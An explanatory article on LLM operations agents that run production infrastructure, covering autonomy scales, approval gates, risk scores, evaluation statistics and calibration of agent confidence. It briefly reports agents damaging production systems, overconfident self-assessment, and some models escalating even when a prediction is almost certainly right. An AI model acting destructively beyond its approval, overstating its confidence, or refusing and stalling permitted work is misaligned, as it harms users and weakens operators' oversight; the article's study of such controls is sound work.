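# Autonomy and human control in LLM multi-agent systems that operate production infrastructure

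## What operations agents do and what they can touch

Production infrastructure is the live servers, networks, databases and cloud services that users depend on. Site reliability engineering (SRE), the engineering discipline of keeping those services working, began at Google in the early 2000s. The *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE defines it as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team".

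Companies have begun to hand part of this work to operations agents, which are language models that choose and call tools in a loop to investigate or change production infrastructure. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) previewed one at its re:Invent conference in 2025 and has since made it generally available (InfoQ, *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, 2026). AWS now calls it Ops Agent. Google uses its own agent, AI Operator, as a first responder to production alerts. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) reports that it has run on thousands of incidents.

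### One incident, from alert to review

An incident is a fault that harms or threatens a live service and needs a response. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, in which a service slows down after a routine deployment (the release of a new version to the live servers). Suppose the service is the checkout of an online shop. Engineers release the new version at 14:00, and by 14:10 a page that used to load in 0.2 seconds takes three seconds.

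The incident starts when monitoring software detects that the checkout's response time has missed its target and pages the engineer on call. Google's *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues) recommends alerting on what customers experience and generally avoiding alerts on a system's internal behaviour, which is a poor guide to whether customers are affected. An alert of the recommended kind shows that the checkout is slow but not why.

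The next step is triage, which means judging how bad the problem is and how large a response it deserves. In a major outage, Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends first getting the system working as well as it can under the circumstances and preserving the logs for later investigation, even though many engineers want to start by looking for the cause.

Engineers diagnose a problem by repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses, using metrics (numbers recorded over time), logs (records of individual events) and traces (the path of one request through many components). Different hypotheses make different predictions: if a new software version is causing slow responses, servers still running the old version should be fast, but if the database is overloaded, servers running either version should be slow. Recent changes are a natural place to look first, since Google attributes roughly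 70% of its outages to changes in a live system, but they are not always the cause. In one case Google describes, an application's response time rose almost tenfold on a Saturday, days after the last change to its code or configuration. Root-cause analysis means continuing this search until the engineer finds the fault that produced the symptoms.

Users do not need the search to finish. They need a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not it removes the underlying fault. An article that O'Reilly published with Google recommends preparing a few "generic" mitigations that work without a full understanding of the outage. The slow checkout has three plausible ones:

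- **Rollback.** The engineer returns the service to the previous version. This works if the new version is the problem. When dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, however, a rollback can also remove bug fixes and security patches, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn.
- **Traffic shift.** The engineer sends requests to another region. This works if the fault is local. If the release caused it, the errors may reappear half an hour later, when the second region receives the same release.
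- **Restart.** The engineer stops the checkout processes and starts them again. This clears anything harmful that has built up in memory, but it starts the same version with the same defects.

So some diagnosis has to come first, enough to identify the kind of failure. A runbook, a set of written instructions for handling a known operational task or fault, helps with this. Google's engineers call theirs playbooks, and Google estimates from its own experience, not a published study, that they improve repair time roughly threefold over improvising.

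After a mitigation, someone has to verify that it worked. AI Operator waits for a set period, and if the alert has not cleared, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation. The last stage is a written review, or postmortem, which covers what happened, what caused it and what should change. Google requires its postmortems to be blameless, reasoning that nobody learns from blaming people for honest mistakes.

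Large incidents need to be managed as well as resolved. Google's *Incident Response* treats these as separate jobs, where managing means coordinating the responders and keeping everyone else informed. Operations agents mostly help resolve incidents, though AWS's agent also posts its findings to chat and ticketing systems.

### What makes a program an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program gives it tools and runs it repeatedly. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool, such as a monitoring query, and gives its arguments, such as the service, metric and time range. The program executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or stops.

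Bilal and colleagues use "agentic" for a system that keeps state across steps, selects tools or actions, and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some stages. They write the record of a run as

E = ((τ₁, y₁), …, (τₙ, yₙ)),

where τᵢ is the i-th tool call with its arguments and yᵢ is the output that came back. In the checkout incident, τ₁ might fetch the list of recent deployments. Its output y₁ includes the 14:00 release, so τ₂ compares response times on the old and new versions. Had y₁ been empty, τ₂ would probably have been something else. Nobody wrote the sequence in advance, which is why the record matters: a reviewer can use it to check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

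A fixed script follows steps written in advance. For example, it might roll back any release if response time jumps within fifteen minutes. This is fast and predictable, but it is the wrong response when the slowdown comes from extra shoppers at a sale that started soon after the release. A chatbot without tools can list the usual causes of a slow checkout, but it cannot inspect the affected system, so the engineer has to paste in the data. A single retrieval pipeline can search for data itself, but it searches only once and then answers. If the logs it finds point to the database, it cannot then query the database.

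Bilal and colleagues tell designers to expect three problems when an agent is free to choose its actions: poor tool choices, malformed arguments, and loops that continue after the task is complete.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant documents or data and giving them to the model before it answers. This supplies information that was not in the model's training data, such as details of a release made that day and, usually, the company's own runbooks. Google's Incident Hypothesis tool retrieves monitoring anomalies, playbooks, logs and similar past incidents, then gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and steps for checking it. An agent can also have retrieval among its tools. Either way, the answer depends on what is retrieved, and Bilal and colleagues point out that an out-of-date instruction can be worse than none when it guides a change.

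A multi-agent system consists of several agents with separate roles or contexts. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, assigns them tasks and combines their results. The agents can save time by working in parallel. For the slow checkout, one agent could read the deployment history while others examine the database and the logs. Google's AI Alert agents query many sources in parallel this way, typically within about two minutes, before the alert reaches a person. Several agents can also handle more text than one, because a model can take in only a limited amount at once and a long investigation reaches that limit. AWS's *What's new* page describes custom agents that delegate to a subagent when they approach it.

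Plans for self-managing computing systems are much older than language models. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out IBM's programme for systems that manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. Its example resembles the checkout incident. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules, and minutes later its tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately reverts to the old version, then uses log files and the dependencies between modules to identify which one caused the fault, and sends a report to a developer. The paper already proposed treating such systems as multi-agent systems.

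Parts of that vision were achieved without language models. Borg, Google's cluster manager, handles thousands of machines entering service, failing and going for repair each day, with no effort from engineers. But such software handles only the conditions its designers specified. Much of the remaining knowledge is in runbooks, tickets and handover notes, and Bilal and colleagues think language models add the ability to work with such text and operational tools together.

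### Reading and changing

Kephart and Chess expected automation to first collect information, then advise, and finally, as people came to trust it, make lower-level decisions and act on them. Today's products fall into the same three groups.

A read action only fetches information, while a write action changes the state of a system. Google's agents reach production through a server that offers both kinds. Its read tools query monitoring data, search logs and inspect computing jobs, and its write tools update incident records, shift traffic and change a service's capacity. Bilal and colleagues add a category in between, for tools that draft a plan or a configuration change without applying it. Recommending a rollback of the checkout falls into this category, while performing the rollback is a write action.

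Vendors treat read-only actions very differently from actions that change systems. When AWS let its agent act on customers' systems in August 2026, it made read-only actions available by default but left actions that create or modify resources off until the customer enables them. Google puts the two in separate products, with AI Alert limited to reading and AI Operator allowed to act. In research, eight of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues found in literature up to August 2026 were read-only, and the other five could draft changes or carry out limited ones.

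The boundary between read and write actions is not always clear in practice. Filing a bug report is a write action, but a mistaken report doesn't harm customers. Diagnosis sometimes requires a change to the live service. An engineer who turns on detailed logging to study a slowdown may make it worse, and then can't tell whether the original fault is growing or the logging is the cause. It seems safer to classify a tool by what it does to the system than by why someone calls it.

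Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that the checkout is slow because of a fault in one region. If the agent can only read, it gives a wrong answer, and the engineer spends five minutes checking it, or longer if the explanation is persuasive. If it can write, it immediately starts moving traffic to a second region. At a quiet hour this may do little harm. At a regional peak the extra load can overwhelm the second region and slow the checkout for shoppers who had no problem before. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also say that the risk of moving traffic depends on when it is done. They add that, because of AI's speed and scale, its mistakes can have a larger blast radius than a human operator's, meaning that they harm more systems or users.

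Deleting data is harder to undo than moving traffic, because the data can be recovered only if a copy exists. Google describes a case from before language models, involving a multi-petabyte cluster of its Bigtable database. To reduce delays, engineers had configured the machines to leave the first of their twelve disks unused. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage and was safe to wipe, and it instantly erased all of the cluster's data. The dataset survived because there were live replicas elsewhere.

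An ordinary program caused that damage, so the danger is not limited to language models, although agents have since damaged production systems too. The program had write access and incorrect information about the system, and nothing checked that information before the program acted on it.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

One remedy is to have a person check each write action before the agent takes it, but waiting for that check can prolong an outage for users. As Google puts it, "Humans add latency." A service that promises 99.99% availability can be down for only about 4.3 minutes in a 30-day month. If a checkout service with that target fails completely and the on-call engineer needs five minutes to wake up and log in, the outage exceeds the month's allowance before the engineer can check anything.

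Some recoveries must finish faster than any procedure that depends on people can. When Google moved its advertising databases onto Borg, it needed each failover, the switch from a failed database to a standby, to cause less than 30 seconds of downtime. A program called Decider, finished in 2009, met that limit 95% of the time. This is good evidence for automating a known response to a known fault, but much weaker evidence for letting an agent act alone on its own diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault.

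A mitigation is also a change to a live system, and such changes cause most of Google's outages. An agent that acts without waiting can end an incident sooner, but it can also turn a slow checkout into a broken one or cause an incident where there was none.

Engineers spend much of an incident looking for evidence, a delay that has nothing to do with approval. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving on-call engineers suggestions from Incident Hypothesis cut the mean time to mitigate (MTTM), the average time until an incident stops harming users, by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also credit dashboards that assemble evidence automatically with reducing MTTM by roughly 44%, but only for the incidents the dashboards support, and they do not describe a controlled test of this effect. Both figures come from Google, which built the tools, but they suggest that agents can shorten outages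 without any authority to make changes.

Companies have drawn up scales of autonomy to decide when agents may act on their own. AWS's agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. Google requires a person's approval for critical operations but lets its agent, AI Operator, carry out mitigations by itself in minor incidents. If an online checkout became slow, AWS's agent would propose a rollback and wait for approval, while Google's might perform the rollback itself if the incident counted as minor.

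## Levels of autonomy and how an agent moves between them

AWS's and Google's agents would respond differently to the slow checkout because the companies run them at different autonomy levels. Each level on an autonomy scale defines which parts of the work an agent may do without a person. Google has published the scale it uses for its own agents, and Bilal and colleagues have proposed another for comparing systems across the field.

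### Google's scale from L0 to L4

Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide incident response into five functions, and each level hands one more of them to software.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Directs a multi-step response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
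| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

In Google's written description, even monitoring is manual at L0, but the table fits ordinary practice better because companies had monitoring software long before they had agents.

In the checkout incident at L0, an engineer gets the alert, reads the graphs, chooses a rollback and runs it. At L1, an agent has already compared the old and new versions and identified the 14:00 release as the likely cause, but the engineer still chooses the rollback and runs it. At L2, the agent prepares the rollback and runs it once the engineer approves. At L3, the agent rolls back by itself, and the engineer may learn of this from a notification.

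Suppose the rollback doesn't help, because the release also changed the database in a way no playbook covers. At L3 a person takes over, while an L4 agent tries something else, undoes any step that makes matters worse, and keeps working until the service is stable.

Google uses L2 as a short stage in which engineers gain confidence in the safety checks, and as a fallback for an agent that normally acts alone but has just failed one of those checks.

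L3 and L4 are less distinct than they appear in the table. Google places AI Operator at L2 and L3, but the agent already looks for another mitigation when its first one fails, and trying alternatives is part of Google's definition of L4. The difference seems to be in how agents handle unfamiliar incidents. AI Operator hands over to a person when it cannot find the root cause or the case falls outside its operating boundaries, whereas an L4 agent would keep working.

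### Four rungs, each with a contract

Google's levels specify who does each piece of work, and leave open most of what has to be in place before software may do it. Bilal and colleagues build those conditions into the definition. Their ladder has four rungs, and they write rung *k* as a contract:

C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k).

T_k is the set of permitted tools, which may read, propose or execute. R_k is the evidence the agent must collect before it concludes or does anything. G_k is the set of gates, meaning checks that the agent cannot bypass. U_k covers the duties to roll changes out in stages, to undo them and to keep records, and B_k sets budgets for cost, time, uncertainty and risk. In shortened form, the four contracts are:

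| Rung | Permitted tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and audit | Budgets and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only copilot | Search, retrieval, summaries, suggested queries | Observations linked to their sources | Redaction, citation and rate-limit rules | Record of queries; nothing to roll out | Capped tool calls; faster searches, few false citations |
| Analyst | The same, plus diagnostic tools such as dependency models | Hypotheses with supporting evidence; checks for contradictions | Stop rules; escalation to a person; no unsupervised writes | Report that includes discarded hypotheses | Capped time; true cause among the top candidates |
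| Write-limited planner-executor | Read tools, tools that draft changes, and a few approved tools that execute them | The exact change, its preconditions, a risk estimate, evidence that rollback will work | Checks against policy and invariants | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation period | Bounded risk and time; quick rollback if service worsens |
| Closed-loop controller | Continuous reading; execution within a narrow set of actions | Continuous record, trigger condition, evidence of recovery | Strict action limits, continuous monitors, automatic rollback | Signed log, rollback record, scheduled audits | Bounded frequency and risk; faster repair |

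An invariant is a property that must stay true through any change, such as every region having enough capacity for its own traffic.

The contract applies to the whole run. The agent must have collected the required evidence, stayed within its budgets and kept the required records, and for every action *a* that it executed, the gate must have returned

g_k(a, E, Π, I) = 1,

where E is the record of tool calls, Π is the company's policy and I is the set of invariants. An agent that guessed correctly and rolled back the checkout without first comparing the two versions would break the contract even though the checkout recovered. That seems right, because the same guess will be wrong on another day. The contract is a design proposal, however, and Bilal and colleagues do not claim that anyone has implemented or validated all of it at every rung.

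The levels of the two scales don't correspond one to one. Copilots and analysts both belong at Google's L1, since a person still approves and acts. A planner-executor may be at L2 or L3, depending on whether one of its gates requires a person's approval. The closed-loop controller is closer to L3 than L4. It works continuously and verifies recovery, but only within a narrow set of actions, whereas Google wants an L4 agent to handle incidents that simple playbooks don't cover.

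### The older theory of levels

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed scales like these long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added that a single number is not enough to describe a system's level of automation, because a designer can automate four functions to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Google's columns for monitoring, investigating, approving and acting match these functions almost exactly. Bilal and colleagues' division of tools into those that read, propose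 and execute is a coarser version of the same idea.

On the ten-level scale, Google's L2 corresponds to level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. L3 is close to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. Google has nothing like level 6, where the computer announces an action and gives the person a limited time to veto it. An agent at that level might announce the checkout rollback at 14:12 and run it at 14:14 unless someone objects. The agent would not have to wait for an engineer who is asleep, but it would also treat the engineer's silence as consent.

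Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge a proposed level first by its effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, over-reliance on the machine and loss of skill. Designers would then consider reliability and the consequences of errors. Google's conditions for promoting an agent concentrate on reliability and risk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Parasuraman et al. on skill, calling it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale. They expect engineers to design guardrails and curate test data instead.

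That might work at L4. It is harder to defend at L3, where people still handle the novel incidents. Engineers would get the hardest cases after losing the routine ones they used to practise on.

### Why a level belongs to a kind of action

An agent for the online shop could reasonably have different levels of autonomy for different actions. It could restart checkout processes and roll back the newest release on its own. It could need an engineer's approval to shift traffic, since the second region might overload. For deleting data, it could be allowed only to draft a plan.

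No single level suits all of these actions. If the whole agent ran at L2, an engineer would have to get up at 3 a.m. to approve a restart, and if it ran at L3, it could delete order records based on its own diagnosis.

There is also a statistical reason to promote an agent separately for each type of action. Suppose an agent has made 400 interventions without an error, of which 380 were restarts and 20 were traffic shifts. The combined record puts its failure rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, the 20 traffic shifts alone only put the failure rate for traffic shifts below about 14%. Promoting the whole agent on its combined record means using restarts as evidence about traffic shifts.

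Even a kind of action may be too broad a category for setting autonomy, since a traffic shift that is harmless at night can cause an outage at a regional peak. Google's execution gateway therefore lowers an L3 request to L2 when the risk is high. But narrower categories contain fewer past cases, so a team that separates night-time traffic shifts from daytime ones has to collect evidence for both.

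### What an agent must show before promotion

Under what Google calls progressive authorization, an agent that can change production starts at L2. It advances to L3 or L4 only for specific, well-bounded scenarios, and only after sustained, statistically significant success against "golden" data, meaning incident records that human experts have verified.

Moving from L0 to L1 often takes little more than having the tools and using them. L2 requires confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way to execute them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues ask for substantially more rigour at L3, because nobody checks the change in real time, and for L4 the agent has to show that it can manage a complex incident from beginning to end.

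To build golden data, Google's software uses chat messages, incident notes and typed commands to reconstruct what human responders did. When the on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software lists the exact mitigations it infers the engineer applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each one. Records that only an automatic labeller has processed are "bronze". "Silver" records also come from a program, but Google calibrates them against the golden ones.

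Every night, an automated evaluation tests the agent on a changing set of recent real incidents. A second language model grades the agent's reasoning and tool calls against the golden record. A fixed rule scores the final mitigation, which must match the record exactly, including the program and version. For example, "roll back the checkout" gets no credit if the record names a particular version.

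Precision is the share of the agent's proposed mitigations that are right, and recall is the share of the needed mitigations that it finds. Precision probably matters more when the agent acts alone, because a wrong mitigation can make the incident worse, while a missed one leaves it to the engineer.

The precision that an evaluation reports is only as good as its labels. Suppose automatic labels mark 97% of an agent's proposals as correct. Experts then check a sample and find that 4% of the proposals marked correct were actually wrong, while 20% of those marked wrong were actually right. The true precision is

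0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.20 ≈ 0.937.

In this invented example, the agent is therefore wrong about 6.3% of the time, more than twice the observed 3%. Google's expert review is meant to close this gap between the observed and actual error rates. Google picks the incidents for review by stratified sampling, drawing some from each of several groups so that the sample is diverse.

Golden data records what an engineer did, which was not necessarily the best action. If the engineer rolled back and the agent would have shifted traffic, the agent's choice counts as wrong even if it would have worked. A replay also can't show what the agent's choice would have caused, such as an overload in the region receiving the traffic.

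### How many successes are enough

Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give the number of incidents or the success rate that Google requires, but a short calculation shows the scale of the problem. Let *p* be the probability that an agent chooses a wrong mitigation. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, a flawless record has to be so long that an agent with a 1% failure rate would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

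0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The agent therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. A hundred is too few, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, it needs 473 trials in total. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

This can take a long time for a single kind of action. A shop that rolls back its checkout ten times a month would need two and a half years to collect 299 cases. Google has far more incidents to draw on than most companies.

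Bilal and colleagues' contract needs a similar calculation. Its risk budget requires that

Pr(V(a, E) = 1) ≤ ε,

where V equals 1 if the action breaks a policy or an invariant. They stress that an independent check has to estimate this probability over a stated range of incidents, and that the language model cannot supply ε, the limit. A model's statement that it is 99% confident is no substitute for the trials.

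The calculation also assumes that all the trials come from the same agent facing the same mix of incidents, and in practice neither stays the same:

- **The agent changes.** A new model, prompt or tool can alter its behaviour on cases it used to get right, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Some agents change without any new release. AWS advertises that its agent reviews past investigations and learns from them, in which case the agent in trial 299 is not quite the one in trial 1.
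- **The infrastructure changes.** Papapanagiotou and colleagues name model drift as a main difficulty, because Google's production systems keep evolving. They also describe organisations aiming for up to four times the engineering productivity with AI coding tools, which would mean many more changes. An agent that learned the checkout's old failures may face new ones next month.
- **Incidents come in clusters.** If one faulty release produces forty alerts and the agent handles all forty correctly, that is closer to one success than to forty.

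Nightly evaluation lets Google test a new version of the agent on recent incidents before releasing it, without waiting for new ones. This evidence is limited, though, because Google also uses the agent's failures to improve it. In one case, the model that graded AI Operator filed a bug report with a plan for correcting the agent's mistake. A later success on the same incident would show that the correction worked, but it would be weak evidence about incidents the agent hasn't seen. The evaluation set therefore has to keep changing, and for rare kinds of incident there may be few new cases to replace the old ones.

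AWS is trying mathematical proof instead. Its Greenlight service, released as a preview on 1 December 2026, turns a customer's rules for an agent into formal constraints and uses automated reasoning to prove that the agent will stay within them (Wheatley, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, 2026). AWS presents this as a replacement for repeated testing. A proof is stronger than 299 trials for rules about what an agent may touch. It could establish that an agent never rolls back anything except the checkout, but not that a rollback is the right response to a particular slowdown. Bilal and colleagues add that even a sound check guarantees only the properties in its model, and that stale evidence can still lead to a bad action. A company would still need trials to learn how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

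### Where deployed systems stand

Most of the published research is about the lower levels of autonomy. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 13 operational systems. Eight are read-only (one copilot and seven analysts), and the other five are write-limited planner-executors. None is a broad closed-loop controller with independent evidence of its safety. Four of the five planner-executors carried out limited actions, and most of the testing took place in sandboxes and other controlled settings.

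None of the 13 had a test of the complete chain, in which an agent proposes a change, something independent verifies it, the agent executes it and the system can then fully undo it. Success at each step separately doesn't show that the whole chain works, because a rollback plan that was sound when the agent drafted it may fail after execution has changed the system. The finding covers only published research, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies describe some of their agents only in engineering reports or not at all.

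Google is among the companies that have gone further. Its AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and L2 for critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how many incidents AI Operator has mitigated alone or how often it was wrong.

AWS has moved its agent from reading to supervised action. AWS wrote the documentation for the preview version with read-only permissions in mind and advised customers not to let the agent modify or delete resources. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the agent's ability to make changes three days after AWS added it in August 2026. In one staged fault, the agent could not restore a missing firewall rule for a database because AWS did not support that operation. In another, it asked for approval, added a missing network route and restored the application. The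 agent refuses to delete resources even with approval. In Google's terms, it works at L2 for the operations that AWS supports and no higher than L1 for the rest.

In December 2026, the start-up NeuBird introduced Incident Command, a product in which the agent acts as incident commander and brings people in when it needs their judgement (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). The company's president says the product can roll out security patches under the customer's own policies and approvals. NeuBird's customers appear to want less autonomy than the product allows. In KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026), Andrew Lee, who works in technical marketing at NeuBird, said that the components for full autonomy exist but adoption is still catching up, and that most customers want detailed controls and thresholds for human approval.

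Microsoft offers the widest choice of the three vendors. Its Azure SRE Agent can operate anything a customer can manage through the Azure command line, and it runs read-only commands without asking for approval, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. For changes to infrastructure, the customer chooses between Review mode, in which the agent waits for approval, and Autonomous mode, in which it acts and then reports. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it ran more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. That total does not show how many fixes a person approved first.

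According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, but the incident response plans and scheduled tasks that start it automatically default to Autonomous. The agent's own setting applies only where a plan or task has none. A customer who creates a response plan for the live checkout and keeps the default therefore gets an agent that acts immediately, even if the agent itself is set to Review, provided it has permission to change the checkout. The same page recommends Review for production incidents.

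Microsoft argues against staying in Review mode forever because, as it wrote in August 2026, a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time". It still considers human review right for irreversible actions with serious consequences. For other actions, it advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of incident in which they always approve them.

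This rightly limits autonomy to a narrow kind of incident, but a few weeks is a short trial. If the agent proposes ten checkout rollbacks in that time and the team approves all ten, the team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%, and that assumes every approval was correct. That may be enough to let an agent restart a test server, but it is weak evidence for letting one change a live checkout unsupervised.

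## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An approval gate holds a write action until a person accepts or rejects it. AWS's agent has one before every change. A company that wants some actions to run without waiting for approval has to decide which ones.

### What makes an action risky

The most obvious property is reversibility. A rollback of the checkout service can be undone within minutes by redeploying the newer version, but a deleted database volume (the virtual disk that holds the database's files) may be gone for good. Bilal and colleagues class actions with well-tested rollback paths as low-risk, and changes with lasting side effects as high-risk. The high-risk changes include permanent configuration edits and schema migrations, which alter how a database organises its data. Similar actions can fall into different classes. Switching to a standby web server that stores no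 data is usually low-risk, while switching to a standby database can lose customers' orders or record them in the wrong sequence.

Whether an action needs approval also depends on its blast radius, meaning how much of the system it could disrupt. Restarting one of fifty checkout processes affects few shoppers, but restarting all fifty at once takes the checkout down. Novelty matters as well, because a configuration change that nobody has made before, unlike a familiar action, has no record of past results.

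The state of the system can make a normally safe action dangerous. For example, a rollback is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*). According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google considers deployments in progress, other active incidents, the time of day, and how much more downtime the service's availability target allows before an agent acts.

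The last property is confidence in the diagnosis. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which an agent proposes a restart and an engineer finds the plan sound and approves it. The restart fails because the real cause was a logic error in a recent configuration change. The wrong diagnosis did little harm because the action was only a restart. If the agent had proposed deleting a supposedly corrupt volume, the same mistake could have destroyed data.

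### Lists of permitted actions and risk scores

The simplest way to use these properties is to sort actions in advance. Google's engineers have a closed set of generic mitigations. Each tool their agent can use has a label such as "safe", "reversible" or "destructive", and the system flags high-risk actions for stricter review. A fixed list is predictable, and a persuasive but wrong explanation from the model cannot change it. The list has these advantages only if a program outside the model enforces it, so Bilal and colleagues want the risk classes in the company's policy, not in the prompt.

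A fixed list of permitted actions ignores circumstances. If the list includes rollbacks, the agent can roll back even in the middle of a configuration change. Google adds a policy layer with rules for particular situations, such as a ban on global restarts at peak traffic.

A risk score calculated for each proposed change is more flexible. Bilal and colleagues suggest

Risk(Δ) = α·Blast(Δ) + β·Novelty(Δ) + γ·(1 − Coverage(Δ)),

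where Δ is the change, Coverage is the extent to which existing tests exercise what it touches, and α, β and γ are weights. The agent may execute the change only if it complies with policy, preserves the invariants and has a score no higher than the limit for the agent's autonomy level.

Suppose an action's score is 0.5 times its blast radius, plus 0.2 times its novelty, plus 0.3 times (1 minus its coverage). Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and an action that scores above 0.3 needs a person's approval. A checkout rollback with a blast radius of 0.2, novelty of 0.1 and coverage of 0.9 scores 0.15 and can go ahead. An unusual configuration change in every region, with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, scores 0.75 and needs approval. Deleting one small database volume with a familiar, well-tested procedure might have values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95. It would score about 0.09, less than the rollback, and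 go ahead without approval even though nobody can undo it.

The formula has no term for reversibility, which Bilal and colleagues handle separately through their risk classes and rollback requirements. A company that adopted only the score would therefore not account for reversibility. It seems better to keep a fixed list of irreversible actions that always need approval and use the score for the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar rule, under which an agent escalates if its probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The agent must therefore escalate an irreversible action even when it is confident of success.

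Besides running an action or asking for approval, a system can refuse it, which is useful when the action is too dangerous to run even with approval. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to sort each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse. The model classifies each action in its context instead of applying one answer to a whole category, and an adjustable threshold makes it more or less cautious without retraining.

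### How far to trust an agent's stated confidence

An agent can also state how likely it is to be right, and a program can require approval whenever that figure is too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derived the best threshold for a simple case in which the person always decides correctly. If a person's time costs c_ℓ and a wrong action costs c_w, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below

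1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

If a mistake would be four times as bad as having to ask, an agent should be at least 75% sure that an action is right before taking it without approval, and that threshold rises to 99.9% if the mistake would be a thousand times as bad.

This works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 75% of the cases where it states 75% confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) found large calibration errors on programming tasks. Agents attempted 100 difficult tasks, and other agents built on the same models then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

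| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have since replaced these three, and repairing code differs from responding to incidents. Still, an agent that predicts a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time would pass many thresholds that it should fail.

A standard statistical adjustment reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to one, but no such adjustment improves the ranking of the answers. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the GPT agent gave the correct one higher confidence only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After adjustment, nearly every solution would get a probability close to the average of 35%, so the probabilities would be well calibrated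 but almost useless for deciding which actions to send to a person.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident, but concluded that their confidence scores are useful for ranking cases by risk, though the scores need recalibrating before they are treated as probabilities.

Handling an incident takes many steps, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an agent can be calibrated at each step but not over the whole run. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence at each of ten steps and is right 95% of the time at each. With that same confidence at each step, it would get all ten right about 60% of the time if the errors are independent, but 95% of the time if the errors always occur together because of one misunderstanding.

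In experiments with four models, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared late. This could be a serious problem for operations agents, which usually read first and make changes towards the end.

Training can make an agent's confidence a better guide to whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its task. In a simulated household environment, its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence indicated which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much less useful for distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task. If this carried over to operations, the agent's confidence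 would be more useful for deciding which incidents to give it than for deciding whether to approve a particular rollback.

A model that is given a correct probability can still make the wrong choice about when to escalate if it applies the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked them to act on it or escalate, in tasks such as approving loans and forecasting hotel cancellations. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. For two other models the fitted value was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certainly right. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how often an agent asks for help, even if the instructions stay the same.

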